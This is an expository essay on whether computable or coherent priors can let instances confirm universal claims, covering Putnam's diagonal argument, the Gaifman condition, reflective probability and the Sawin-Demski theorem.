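Hilary Putnam argued in 1963, in a critique of Carnap, that no computable method could learn every computable regularity. A simple version of his diagonal argument starts with a program that computes a prior P over sequences of bits, where P gives every finite sequence a positive probability. A second program uses the first to write a sequence. At each step it calculates, to within 0.1, the probability P gives to the next bit being 1, given the bits written so far. If the result is at least 0.5, it writes 0; otherwise it writes 1.

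The program always writes a bit that has probability at most 0.6 under P, given the earlier bits. The first n bits therefore have probability at most 0.6^n, and the whole sequence has probability 0, even though it is computable. Let φ(n) be "observed bit n agrees with bit n of this sequence". Even if every observed instance is true, a reasoner with prior P gives the universal claim probability 0 and the next instance probability at most 0.6. Giving this sequence some weight produces a new computable prior, but the same construction then produces another sequence to which the new prior gives probability 0.

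Solomonoff's prior avoids this argument only because it isn't computable. Tom Sterkenburg's 2019 paper on Putnam's argument concludes that this escape fails. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, again concludes that a generalised form of the argument defeats the attempt at a universal predictor. If limit-computable priors count as usable methods, the same construction gives, for each such prior, a limit-computable sequence that the prior does not cover. No prior that a reasoner can compute covers all computable sequences. Sterkenburg compares this with the basic lesson from machine learning that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

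A natural response is to use a computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior. But the prior also faces the objection that it depends on the choice of universal machine. On a sufficiently odd machine, the simplest continuation of a thousand 1s may be a string of 0s. Defenders usually reply that the choice hardly matters in the long run, because priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as the data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply fails for computable approximations, because two of them need not converge to one another.

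Putnam's construction shows how two computable priors can fail to converge. Let P be one computable prior and s the sequence constructed to defeat it. Let a second prior put half its weight on s and spread the other half as P does. This second prior is also computable, and it allows everything that P allows. If the data follow s, a reasoner with the second prior becomes almost certain of each next bit, while a reasoner with P never gives the next bit a probability above 0.6. So, as Neth argues, defenders of Solomonoff's method must either accept that its predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of language or keep a prior that nobody can use.

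### A prior over the sentences of a logic

Solomonoff's prior is defined on sequences of observations, whereas a universal claim may contain further quantifiers or quantify over properties and functions. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther construct a prior for all the sentences of a higher-order logic, which can express such claims. They want P to be coherent and to satisfy two further conditions. The Gaifman condition is that the probability of a universal claim equals the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances. The Cournot condition, which they name after Antoine Augustin Cournot, is that P gives a positive probability to every sentence that has a "separating" model. In a separating model, any two functions that differ do so for some argument that has a name in the language, so every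 false universal claim has a named counterexample.

These conditions are what confirmation by instances requires. Since the universal claim implies C_n,

P(∀n φ(n) | C_n) = P(∀n φ(n)) / P(C_n).

This tends to 1 exactly when P(C_n) tends to P(∀n φ(n)) and P(∀n φ(n)) is positive. The Gaifman condition guarantees the limit, and Cournot's condition makes the probability positive. Hutter and his colleagues also prove the converse, that P must satisfy both conditions if instances can confirm every universal claim that has a separating model.

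To build such a P, list all the sentences that have a separating model and choose one separating model for each. Give the model chosen for the ith sentence a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is then the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. The ith sentence is true in its own model, so its probability is at least 1/(i(i+1)), which is about one in a million for the thousandth sentence. The Gaifman condition holds because all the weight lies on separating models, where a universal claim is true whenever all its named instances are.

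No program can carry this out, because no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that have a separating model. The reasoner would also need to know which other sentences are true in each model it chose. Hutter and his colleagues describe a reasoning agent that uses the prior to judge whether all ravens are black, but they call it fictitious because it can't be computed, and they leave open how to approximate it. They also doubt that the reasoner could take the shortcut of assigning probabilities only to sentences without quantifiers, such as "raven 7 is black". There seems to be no simple local rule for these assignments that lets instances confirm every universal claim. The prior has to give weight to quantified sentences from the start, even if the reasoner only wants to predict the next raven's color.

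### When the reasoner learns more than the instances

These results assume that the reasoner learns only the instances of the universal claim. Other evidence can keep the reasoner from ever becoming confident in the claim, even if the claim is true and starts with a high probability. For example, a reasoner might give probability 1/2 to each of two theories about an infinite sequence of bits, numbered from 0. On the "even" theory, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are tosses of a fair coin. On the "odd" theory, the roles are reversed. The claim "all even bits are 0" then also has probability 1/2, because it is certain on the even theory and has probability 0 on the odd one.

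Suppose that every bit the reasoner sees is 0. Bit 0 was certain to be 0 under the even theory but had only a 1/2 chance of being 0 under the odd theory, so the probability of the even theory rises to 2/3. Bit 1 had a 1/2 chance of being 0 under the even theory but was certain to be 0 under the odd theory, so the probability of the even theory falls to 1/2. Each further pair of bits has the same effect, so the probability of "all even bits are 0" alternates between 2/3 and 1/2 forever, although the claim is true and the reasoner never sees a counterexample.

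This doesn't contradict the standard convergence theorem for conditioning, by which the probability of such a claim tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences with prior probability 0. The sequence of all 0s belongs to this set. Each theory gives probability 2^−m to the first 2m bits all being 0, since m of them are coin tosses. This probability tends to 0 as m grows, so the reasoner's prior probability for the whole sequence is 0.

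If the reasoner conditions on the even bits alone, the oscillation disappears. The first m even bits are all 0 with probability 1 under the even theory and 2^−m under the odd theory, so the claim has probability 1/(1 + 2^−m). This is 1024/1025 after ten even bits, and it tends to 1. Zeros in odd positions cause the oscillation, because each supports the odd theory as strongly as a zero in an even position supports the even theory. A reasoner who has seen the odd bits can't reasonably ignore them just to obtain convergence.

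Changing the prior seems better. If the sequence of all 0s has prior weight one in a million and the two theories share the rest equally, then after 80 zeros the claim's probability is within one in a million of 1. In general, if the full data sequence has positive prior probability, the reasoner eventually becomes almost certain of that sequence, and so of every claim that is true of it. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable sequence positive probability, so it prevents this kind of oscillation on all of them. A computable prior can't guarantee this, because Putnam's argument shows that it gives some computable sequence probability 0.

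## The Gaifman condition: a universal claim as likely as all its instances together

Coherence allows a universal claim to be less probable than the limit of P(C_n). The Gaifman condition forbids this. It requires that, for every property φ that the language can express,

P(∀n φ(n)) = the limit of P(C_n) as n grows.

Haim Gaifman introduced the condition in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him two years later. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, state it for existential claims, requiring the probability of "some number has φ" to be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n−1)" as n grows. The universal and existential versions are equivalent because "some number has φ" is the negation of "every number lacks φ".

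Since φ may itself contain quantifiers, one can apply the condition repeatedly. Let W(n) be "swan n is white", and consider the claim that there are infinitely many white swans, or in other words that for every x there is a y above x with W(y). Under the condition, its probability is

the limit, as x grows, of the limit, as m grows, of P(W(x+1) or W(x+2) or … or W(m)).

If we assume the truths of arithmetic, the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers therefore determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Obtaining those probabilities requires one more limit each time the quantifiers alternate.

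### How far instances can raise a claim

Conditioning on the first n instances raises the claim's probability from p = P(∀n φ(n)) to p/P(C_n). As n grows, this tends to p/L, where L is the limit of P(C_n). If p is positive, the limit p/L is 1 when the Gaifman condition holds, which is why Hutter and his colleagues needed the condition. If it fails, p/L is below 1. For example, if p = 0.3 and L = 0.5, the claim's probability can never exceed 0.6, however many instances turn out true.

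This ceiling doesn't harm the reasoner's predictions. After n true instances, the probability that the next m are also true is P(C_(n+m))/P(C_n), which is at least L/P(C_n), and this bound tends to 1 as n grows, whatever m is. So in the example, the reasoner becomes almost certain that it will never find a counterexample, while the probability it gives to there being one stays above 0.4. Carnap might not have minded, since he cared mainly about new instances, and such a reasoner would bet on those sensibly. These beliefs are much odder for someone who thinks that 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers.

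### Convergence to the truth

Gaifman and Snir add "empirical" symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as a predicate H(n) for "toss n lands heads". A world specifies which tosses land heads. In every world, the arithmetical symbols keep their usual meaning and the variables range over only the standard numbers. The reasoner goes through a sequence of sentences, learning whether each one is true. The sequence is "separating" if any two different worlds disagree about at least one of its sentences. If H is the only empirical symbol, the sentences H(0), H(1), H(2) and so on are separating, because two different worlds must differ on at least one toss.

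Their theorem holds for any P that satisfies the Gaifman condition and any separating sequence. For every sentence ψ, the probability of ψ given the evidence so far tends to 1 in worlds where ψ is true and to 0 in worlds where it is false, except in a set of worlds with probability 0.

The theorem covers claims that no finite evidence could verify or refute, such as "heads come up infinitely often". Suppose a reasoner gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin: that it is fair, and that its chance of heads is 1/4 on the first toss, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. A fair coin almost surely lands heads infinitely often, but a coin with these shrinking chances almost surely doesn't, because the chances have a finite sum. The probability that the first twenty tosses all land tails is about one in a million if the coin is fair and 11/21 if its chances shrink. After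 seeing twenty tails, the reasoner gives "heads come up infinitely often" a probability of about two in a million.

Gaifman and Snir also show that if two reasoners see the same evidence, and their priors give probability 0 to exactly the same events, then almost surely the largest difference between their probabilities over all sentences tends to 0 as the evidence accumulates. They call a prior "dogmatic" if it gives probability 0 to a consistent sentence, since no evidence can then raise that probability. So reasoners who are dogmatic about the same things should expect to come to agree.

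The Gaifman condition depends on the assumption that the worlds contain only standard numbers. Two completions of PA can agree on every instance of a universal claim and disagree about the claim itself, so a reasoner who considers both possible can see every instance without learning which is right.

The exceptional set of worlds has probability 0 only under the reasoner's own prior, so the theorem shows that the reasoner will expect to converge to the truth, not that it will. Gaifman and Snir call such results "inner answers" for this reason and compare them to the law of large numbers. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) takes up a complaint associated with Gordon Belot, that Bayesian epistemology leaves reasoners no choice but to believe that they will converge. The complaint has some force, because the reasoner who was undecided between the "even" and "odd" theories of a bit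 sequence oscillated forever on a sequence of 0s, to which it had given probability 0 in advance.

If arithmetic can define P on quantifier-free empirical sentences, then "the probability of ψ converges to ψ's truth value" is itself a sentence of the language. It has probability 1, so it is true in every world that satisfies all the sentences of probability 1. Gaifman and Snir treat such worlds as random in a strong sense, and get weaker notions of randomness by requiring worlds to satisfy only the probability-1 sentences of limited complexity. Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando study convergence for reasoners with limited computing power in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2026).

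### Where the missing probability goes

When the condition fails, L − p is the total probability of the completions in which every instance holds but the universal claim is false, with only non-standard numbers as counterexamples.

Kolmogorov's axiom does not prevent this, because it applies only if no outcome belongs to every one of the events "C_n is true but the universal claim is false". Here the outcomes are completions, and some of them may belong to all these events.

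Every coherent P satisfies the axiom, as Mercier and colleagues prove. Take a sequence of sentences in which each implies the one before, and suppose that no completion contains them all. Then PA is inconsistent with the whole sequence. A proof of the contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences. The last of these implies the others, so PA refutes it. That sentence and all later ones therefore have probability 0. Countable additivity over completions thus follows from coherence, and requiring it places no further restriction on P.

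Restricting the possible worlds is another way to get the condition. Inductive logicians have usually imagined a list of named individuals that includes everything there is. Mercier and colleagues give several motives for this "fixed domain". An empiricist may think that no uncertainty should remain once everything on the list has been observed. Someone more practical may care only about individuals we could come across. In a world with a fixed domain, a universal claim is false only if some named individual is a counterexample. The claim is therefore true in exactly the worlds where every C_n is true, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that a fixed domain implies the Gaifman condition.

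This conclusion needs countable additivity as an extra assumption, because countable additivity is no longer automatic when the domain is fixed. A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets is a counterexample. Its probabilities add up for finitely many exclusive events, but not for infinitely many. If φ(k) is "ticket k loses", every C_n has probability 1, but "every ticket loses" has probability 0, even though no world contains an unnumbered ticket. The proof by Mercier and colleagues takes countable additivity from a lemma they credit to Gaifman and Snir, but Gaifman and Snir's version of the lemma assumes the Gaifman condition. The result is correct if countable additivity is added as an assumption.

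### A reasoner with beliefs about its own probabilities

The gap can be as large as 1. An example comes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop where Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász were looking for a way around Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they showed that a language can still contain a symbol for its own probability function.

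*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the main requirement, a "reflection principle". Whenever a < P(φ) < b for fractions a and b, P must give probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of φ is between a and b". The reasoner can then state its own probabilities to any finite precision, though not exactly. A fixed-point theorem shows that a coherent P satisfying this principle exists, but doesn't give a way to compute it.

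Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences yields a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, then by the reflection principle P would assign probability 1 to "the probability of G is below 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1.

For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, P(G) = 1 lies between 1 − 1/n and 2, so the reflection principle gives probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of G exceeds 1 − 1/n". But a number that exceeds 1 − 1/n for every n can't be below 1, so the universal claim "for every n, the probability of G exceeds 1 − 1/n" implies that G is false. Because P(G) = 1, the universal claim has probability 0, even though every finite conjunction of its instances has probability 1.

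In the completions that receive this probability, the number denoted by "the probability of G" is less than 1 by a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every standard n, so any counterexample n must be non-standard. *Reflective Probability Distributions and Standard Models of Arithmetic* uses the same sentence to prove that every coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. Here, a complete theory is standard if it agrees with the truths about the ordinary numbers and its probability symbol describes an ordinary real-valued function.

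The same post constructs a measure over standard theories that is only finitely additive and satisfies a version of the reflection principle. This removes the non-standard numbers, but the Gaifman condition still fails, as it does in the infinite lottery. The new measure gives each sentence the same probability as P did, so the instances about G still have probability 1 and the universal claim still has probability 0.

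It also affects the reflection principle itself. A participant in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out that P gives probability 1 to every instance of the principle but probability 0 to the principle as a single universal claim. Another comment compares the imprecision to rounding in computer arithmetic, where a sensible programmer never relies on exact comparisons. This defence seems fair if one only asks whether a probability lies in some given interval, but a universal claim combines infinitely many such questions, and no rounding error is small enough for all of them.

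### Why the condition leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic

Many different priors satisfy the Gaifman condition for claims about swans or coins, but only one does for claims about numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition for every sentence of arithmetic, then P gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers.

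A finite computation can check some sentences, such as "17 is prime". Of these, PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so a coherent P gives them probabilities of 1 and 0 respectively.

A Π1 sentence has the form ∀n φ(n), where each φ(n) is checkable. If the sentence is true, PA proves every C_n, so every P(C_n) is 1, and by the Gaifman condition P(∀n φ(n)) = 1. If it is false, some φ(k) is false and has probability 0. The universal sentence implies φ(k), so its probability is also 0. Every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to the negation of a Π1 sentence, so P also assigns 1 to true Σ1 sentences and 0 to false ones.

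The twin prime conjecture is an example of a Π2 sentence. Its instances are Σ1 sentences, so P already gives 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. If all the instances are true, the union bound gives any finite conjunction of them probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then gives the conjecture probability 1. If some instance is false, the conjecture has probability 0. The same argument works for Π3 sentences, whose instances are Σ2, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one at some level of this hierarchy, so the argument applies to all of them.

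The printed theorem needs two small repairs. It starts from Σ1 sentences and relies on PA proving all the true ones, but PA doesn't refute all the false ones. For example, if PA is consistent, "PA is inconsistent" is a false Σ1 sentence that PA can't refute. Starting from checkable sentences and using the Gaifman condition for the first quantifier solves this. The printed theorem also makes the probability of "φ or ψ", for exclusive φ and ψ, the product of their probabilities, but the proof needs the sum. This must be a misprint, because "0 = 1 or 0 = 0" and "0 = 0" both have probability 1, so the product rule would give "0 = 1" probability 1 as well.

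By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define this P. If one did, we could again use self-reference to construct a sentence T equivalent to "P doesn't give T probability 1". If T is true, P gives it probability 1, so T is false. If T is false, P gives it probability 0, so T is true.

A reasoner that satisfies the condition would be certain of Con(PA), which is reasonable enough. But it would also have to be certain, before checking any cases, whether Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and every other statement of arithmetic are true or false. The ratio p/P(C_n) is then always 1/1 or 0/1, or undefined if C_n is false. So although the condition lets instances confirm a universal claim, checking instances cannot change this reasoner's belief in any claim of arithmetic.

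The argument from Tarski's theorem fails if the condition covers only sentences with at most a fixed number of quantifier alternations, because arithmetic can define truth for each such class. This restricted condition takes less computational power to satisfy, but no P that is both coherent and limit-computable satisfies even the version for Π1 sentences.

### Requiring definability only for observations

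Gaifman and Snir knew that none of their probability functions P is definable on all sentences, and they proposed a weaker standard. They count P as definable if some arithmetical formula defines its values on just the elementary empirical sentences. These are combinations of basic observation reports without quantifiers, such as "toss 5 lands heads and toss 7 doesn't". Their justification is that, under the Gaifman condition, the values on these sentences determine all the others. The usual model of a fair coin meets this standard and is even computable on these sentences, since it gives any particular pattern of k tosses the probability 2^−k.

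Even when the probabilities of instances determine the probability of a universal claim, the reasoner may be unable to compute it. Suppose there is a lamp for each computer program e, and R(e, n) means "lamp e is on at step n". P makes R(e, n) certain unless program e halts at exactly step n, in which case R(e, n) has probability 1/2, independently of the other lamps. The reasoner can calculate the probability of any elementary sentence by running a few programs for a limited number of steps, so P is computable by the weaker standard. But "lamp e is on at every step" has probability 1 if program e never halts and 1/2 if it does. A reasoner who could calculate this probability to within 0.1 could tell which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general.

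If the instances are elementary sentences, the reasoner can calculate P(C_n) for larger and larger n. These values are upper bounds that fall towards the probability of the universal claim, but the reasoner doesn't know how much further they will fall. For a claim with two nested limits, such as "infinitely many swans are white", it doesn't have such bounds. Gaifman and Snir also prove that priors that give positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences must be harder to define, even by the weaker standard. Putnam's diagonal argument leads to a similar conclusion for computable sequences.

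Mercier and colleagues object that the proposal defeats the purpose of having a rich language. Elementary sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the definable part of P has nothing to do with the more complex hypotheses that arithmetic was included to express. This objection seems right about uncertainty in mathematics, which the proposal excludes completely, but too harsh about empirical hypotheses. For example, "Every prime-numbered toss lands heads" uses arithmetic to pick out the tosses, yet a computable prior on elementary sentences still gives the reasoner better and better upper bounds on the hypothesis's probability.

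### What a reasoner can have without the condition

Mercier and colleagues prefer to give up the fixed domain and with it the Gaifman condition. They require only coherence over PA extended with some empirical predicates. A single completion is the simplest limit-computable assignment of this kind, but it is useless for learning because conditioning never changes a probability of 0 or 1. They therefore take a weighted average of several completions that start from different observation reports, for example one in which the first swan is white and one in which it isn't. Conditioning on the first swan's color then shifts the weights. The conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, since each is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers.

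They would have liked something between computable and limit-computable, namely a P whose values the reasoner can approach from one known side, so that at each stage it has, for example, a lower bound on the probability. They prove that no coherent P over PA has this property in either direction. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), rising lower bounds on the probability of ¬φ give falling upper bounds on the probability of φ. A program that produced lower bounds for every sentence would therefore also give upper bounds, and could run until the two were arbitrarily close. P would then be computable, which is impossible for a coherent P.

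A reasoner could instead keep the fixed domain and give up countable additivity. The infinite lottery shows that this avoids the Gaifman condition, but it doesn't make P any more accessible. The same arithmetical sentences are true in every world that contains only the standard numbers, so any P over such worlds gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, whether or not P is countably additive. Tarski's theorem therefore applies again.

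In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues for a more general obstacle. He claims that no computable probability on a family of events generated from a countable list can be finitely additive without being countably additive. Since no one is obliged to do the impossible, he concludes that having such credences can't be a norm for reasoners with limited computing power. His proof uses the fact that computable functions are continuous. A program must give an approximate answer after reading only a finite part of an event's description, so it must give similar answers for events with similar descriptions.

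The proof also wrongly assumes that a growing sequence of events always approaches its union in the relevant sense. For example, the union of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on is the set of all positive whole numbers. His description of that full set includes the finite piece of information "contains every number except perhaps 5", but none of the sets in the sequence satisfies it.

The general claim also seems to have a simple counterexample, which assigns probabilities only to sets of tickets that are finite or leave out finitely many tickets. Finite sets get probability 0 and the others get probability 1. This assignment is finitely but not countably additive, and a program can compute it by waiting until the description shows which sort of set it has. Lopez-Wild still seems right about the infinite lottery when every set of tickets has a probability. For a set such as the even-numbered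 tickets, any finite part of the description also fits some finite set, with probability 0, and some set that leaves out finitely many tickets, with probability 1, so the program can never safely commit to an answer.

The requirements can be ranked by how hard the easiest P that meets them is to compute:

| Requirement on P | Easiest P that meets it |
|---|---|
| Consistent probabilities for elementary empirical sentences only | Computable |
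| Coherence over PA | Limit-computable, but not computable |
| Coherence over PA, and the Gaifman condition up to a fixed number of quantifier alternations (at least one quantifier) | Arithmetically definable, but not limit-computable |
| Coherence over PA, and the Gaifman condition for every sentence | Not arithmetically definable |

The largest jump for a practical reasoner is probably the first one, from computable to limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues compare limit-computability with large-sample statistics, which also offers guarantees only in the limit. But a limit-computable P comes with no convergence rate, whereas statisticians can often say how fast their estimates converge, and sensible ones don't trust a method that converges too slowly.

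The obstacle remains even if theorems don't have to be certain. A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that no computable assignment can give every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a value below 1/2. For any program f that assigns a fraction to each sentence, there is a sentence D equivalent to "f gives D at most 1/2". If f gives D at most 1/2, PA can prove this by carrying out the calculation, so D is a theorem and should have a value above 1/2. If f gives D more than 1/2, PA can prove that too, so it refutes D, which should then have a value below 1/2.

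A computable reasoner must therefore give probability 1/2 or less to some sentences that PA proves, or 1/2 or more to some that PA disproves. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that the reasoner draw conclusions from what it has already learned. Once it has learned A and that A implies B, it should give B probability 1, but it needn't be certain of theorems whose proofs it has never seen. They leave open whether a computable P can do this in a way that still counts as learning logic.

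## Believing every universal claim that has not been refuted

A computable reasoner can't be coherent, but it may still be able to converge to the truth about every universal claim. For Π1 sentences, a test-and-trust rule does this with very little computation. The reasoner checks the instances in order, gives the claim probability 1 − 1/n after n successes, and drops the probability to 0 permanently at the first failure. The probability tends to 1 if the claim is true and ends at 0 if it is false.

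The rule's probability after n successful checks, 1 − 1/n, is an arbitrary choice, and 1 − 2^−n would converge just as well. It looks sensible because Haldane's mixture gives almost the same value, 1 − 1/(n+2), but Haldane derived his from a prior. The rule's probabilities can also be badly wrong for a long time. After a billion checks, the claim "no number equals a trillion" has probability 0.999999999, although PA refutes it in a few lines.

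No computable function of a claim's length bounds how long such an error can last. If one did, a program could settle every Π1 sentence by checking its instances up to the bound. It could then decide every sentence of the form "program e never halts", which Turing's theorem shows is impossible.

The rule also ignores logical relations between claims. Take a program that calculates the 10^100th decimal digit of π. "The program never outputs an even digit" and "the program never outputs an odd digit" are both Π1 sentences, and they can't both be true. But until the program finishes, the rule gives each a probability close to 1.

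### Learning in the limit

In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam published separate studies of limit-computable questions, which are those a procedure can settle if it may change its answer finitely many times. A procedure that answers "yes" until it finds a counterexample settles any Π1 sentence with at most one change. "Goldbach's conjecture is true and some odd number is perfect" may take two changes, from "no" to "yes" when the procedure finds an odd perfect number and back to "no" if it later finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

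Kevin Kelly applied the same idea to empirical questions in his 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) gives an example in Kelly's framework. Alice has promised to keep enough collateral in an account that Bob can inspect at every time step, and the account starts with enough. Bob can settle in the limit whether the account falls short at most k times and eventually always has enough. He answers "yes" while there is enough and "no" while there isn't, and after the account has fallen short more than k times he answers "no" for good. He changes his answer at most 2k + 1 times. But if the number of shortfalls has no limit, Bob can't settle in the limit whether the account will eventually always have enough.

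To see why, suppose Alice knows Bob's method and wants it to fail. She keeps the account short until he answers "no", then keeps it full until he answers "yes", and so on. Bob either keeps changing his answer forever or settles on a wrong one. If he settles on "yes", the account stays short forever, and if he settles on "no", it stays full forever.

In arithmetic, a sentence about the reasoner's own output can do the same job as Alice. Let P_m(ψ) be the probability that some computable rule gives to ψ at stage m. Gödel's method yields a sentence θ that is provably equivalent to

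"P_m(θ) < 1/2 for infinitely many m".

This is a Π2 sentence, because it amounts to "for every x there is an m above x with P_m(θ) < 1/2", and a program can check whether P_m(θ) < 1/2 by running the rule. If P_m(θ) tended to 1, only finitely many of its values would be below 1/2, so θ would be false. If P_m(θ) tended to 0, θ would be true. So no computable rule converges to the truth on every Π2 sentence. However, θ depends on the rule. For any single fixed sentence, either "always answer 1" or "always answer 0" is a rule that gets it right, even if nobody knows which.

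A rule can still assign probabilities that tend to 1 for all true Π2 sentences and only true ones. For the twin prime conjecture, let the probability be 1 − 1/(k+1), where k is the number of twin pairs found so far. There are 35 pairs below 1,000, which gives 35/36, or about 0.97. If there are infinitely many pairs, the probability tends to 1. If there were only a million, it would stop at about 0.999999. The same method works for any Π2 sentence if k counts how many of its instances, taken in order, the reasoner has confirmed. However, the probability of a false sentence can stay very close to 1 forever instead of tending to 0.

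### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

These rules treat each sentence separately, and the problem becomes harder if the reasoner's limiting probabilities must also be consistent with one another. *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (Demski, 2013), an online thread about the prior that Hutter and his colleagues had proposed, reports that participants in a MIRI workshop that month concluded that the Gaifman condition was probably a bad idea. Demski had suggested changing his own prior over sentences along similar lines, and Will Sawin had shown that this led to bad results.

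Sawin and Demski wrote up the result in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* announced its release the following year. The theorem is that if a computable sequence P_m converges to a limit P_∞ that gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and has "some plausible coherence properties", then some short, true Π2 sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

The abstract doesn't list the coherence properties, but Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, call them a very weak form of coherence in the limit. The proof below is a reconstruction and may differ from Sawin and Demski's. The only coherence property it needs is that P_∞(A) + P_∞(B) ≤ 1 whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true.

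For any ε above 0, such as one in a million, let θ now be a sentence provably equivalent to "P_m(θ) < ε for infinitely many m". Suppose θ is false. Then there is a stage t after which P_m(θ) never falls below ε. "For every m above t, P_m(θ) ≥ ε" is therefore a true Π1 sentence, and its limiting probability is 1. PA proves that this sentence and θ are not both true, so P_∞(θ) = 0. But the values P_m(θ) can't converge to 0 if they stay at or above ε, so θ must be true. P_m(θ) is therefore below ε infinitely often, and since the values converge, their limit is at most ε.

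Anyone who knows that the reasoner meets the theorem's conditions can follow this proof and accept θ, but the reasoner itself gives θ a probability of at most ε, even with unlimited time to think.

The sentence θ can be short because it needs only a description of the program for P_m and a name for ε, and very small numbers can have short names. Its length matters if we want every true sentence of L symbols to have a limiting probability of at least 2^−L. If θ has 10,000 symbols, this minimum is about 10^−3,010. If ε is 10^−1,000,000, which takes only a few symbols to write, the limiting probability of θ is far below that minimum.

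We can also put the shrinking threshold inside the sentence. Let θ* be equivalent to "for every k above 0, P_m(θ*) < 1/k for infinitely many m", which is still Π2. If θ* were false, P_m(θ*) would stay at or above some fixed 1/k from some stage on, giving the same contradiction as before. So θ* is true and its limiting probability is exactly 0. PA doesn't refute θ*, because it is true, but the reasoner becomes certain in the limit that it is false, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues describe the theorem as a conflict with non-dogmatism.

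### Why a coherent reasoner can't meet the conditions

The proof uses only one consequence of coherence. Another is that P_∞(A) ≤ P_∞(B) whenever PA proves that A implies B. This means the limiting probability of θ can't be below ε either. If it were, P_m(θ) would stay below ε after some stage t. "For every m above t, P_m(θ) < ε" would then be a true Π1 sentence with limiting probability 1. Since that sentence implies θ, θ would also have limiting probability 1, which is a contradiction. The limit must therefore be exactly ε, and P_m(θ) must keep crossing ε forever.

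This is strange but not contradictory. We can get a contradiction by replacing the probabilities with yes-or-no answers, which rule out values like ε. Suppose P_∞ is limit-computable and coherent and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

1. As in the proof by Mercier and colleagues that no coherent P is computable, use the values of P_∞ to choose each sentence or its negation, always keeping a positive probability. This gives a completion X of PA. Since the values of P_∞ are limit-computable, so is X.
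2. X contains every true Π1 sentence. The negation of such a sentence has probability 0, and step 1 never chooses a sentence of probability 0.
3. Because X is limit-computable, there is a program whose guesses about whether X contains a given sentence eventually settle on the right answer. Let χ be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "the program rejects χ at infinitely many stages".
4. If X contains χ, the program accepts χ at every stage after some stage t. "The program accepts χ at every stage after t" is then a true Π1 sentence, so X contains it. But it implies that χ is false, so X is inconsistent.
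5. If X doesn't contain χ, the program rejects χ at every stage after some stage t. "The program rejects χ at every stage after t" is then a true Π1 sentence, so X contains it. But it implies χ, so X must contain χ after all.

So no such P_∞ exists. This also shows why no limit-computable coherent P can satisfy the Gaifman condition even for Π1 sentences, since the condition would make P certain of every true Π1 sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues state this incompatibility in *Logical Induction*, separately from Sawin and Demski's theorem. That theorem describes what a reasoner that meets its conditions must get wrong, while the derivation here shows that no fully coherent reasoner can meet them.

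The theorem still applies to some less coherent reasoners. For example, a reasoner could use the test-and-trust rule for sentences written in Π1 form and give every other sentence probability 0. This reasoner has the one coherence property that the proof needs, because only true sentences have positive limiting probability. It does as badly as the theorem leads us to expect, since it gives probability 0 to every true sentence written in Π2 form.

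The contradiction doesn't require full coherence. Suppose the reasoner keeps a verdict on each sentence that starts at "no", switches to "yes" when the sentence's probability reaches 2/3, and switches back to "no" when it falls to 1/3. Because the probabilities converge, each verdict changes only finitely often. If the final verdict is "yes", the limiting probability is at least 1/3, and if it is "no", the limiting probability is at most 2/3.

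Now let χ be equivalent to "the verdict on χ is 'no' at infinitely many stages". If the final verdict is "yes", a true Π1 sentence refutes χ, so the limiting probability of χ should be 0. If the final verdict is "no", a true Π1 sentence implies χ, so the limiting probability of χ should be 1. Both cases are impossible. This argument uses only the two rules about exclusion and implication, so a reasoner that follows both can't be certain of every true Π1 sentence in the limit.

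The thermostat argument also rules out a coherent reasoner that only comes close, giving every true Π1 sentence a limiting probability of at least 0.7. The limiting probability of χ would then be at most 0.3 if the final verdict were "yes" and at least 0.7 if it were "no", and neither is compatible with the thermostat's thresholds.

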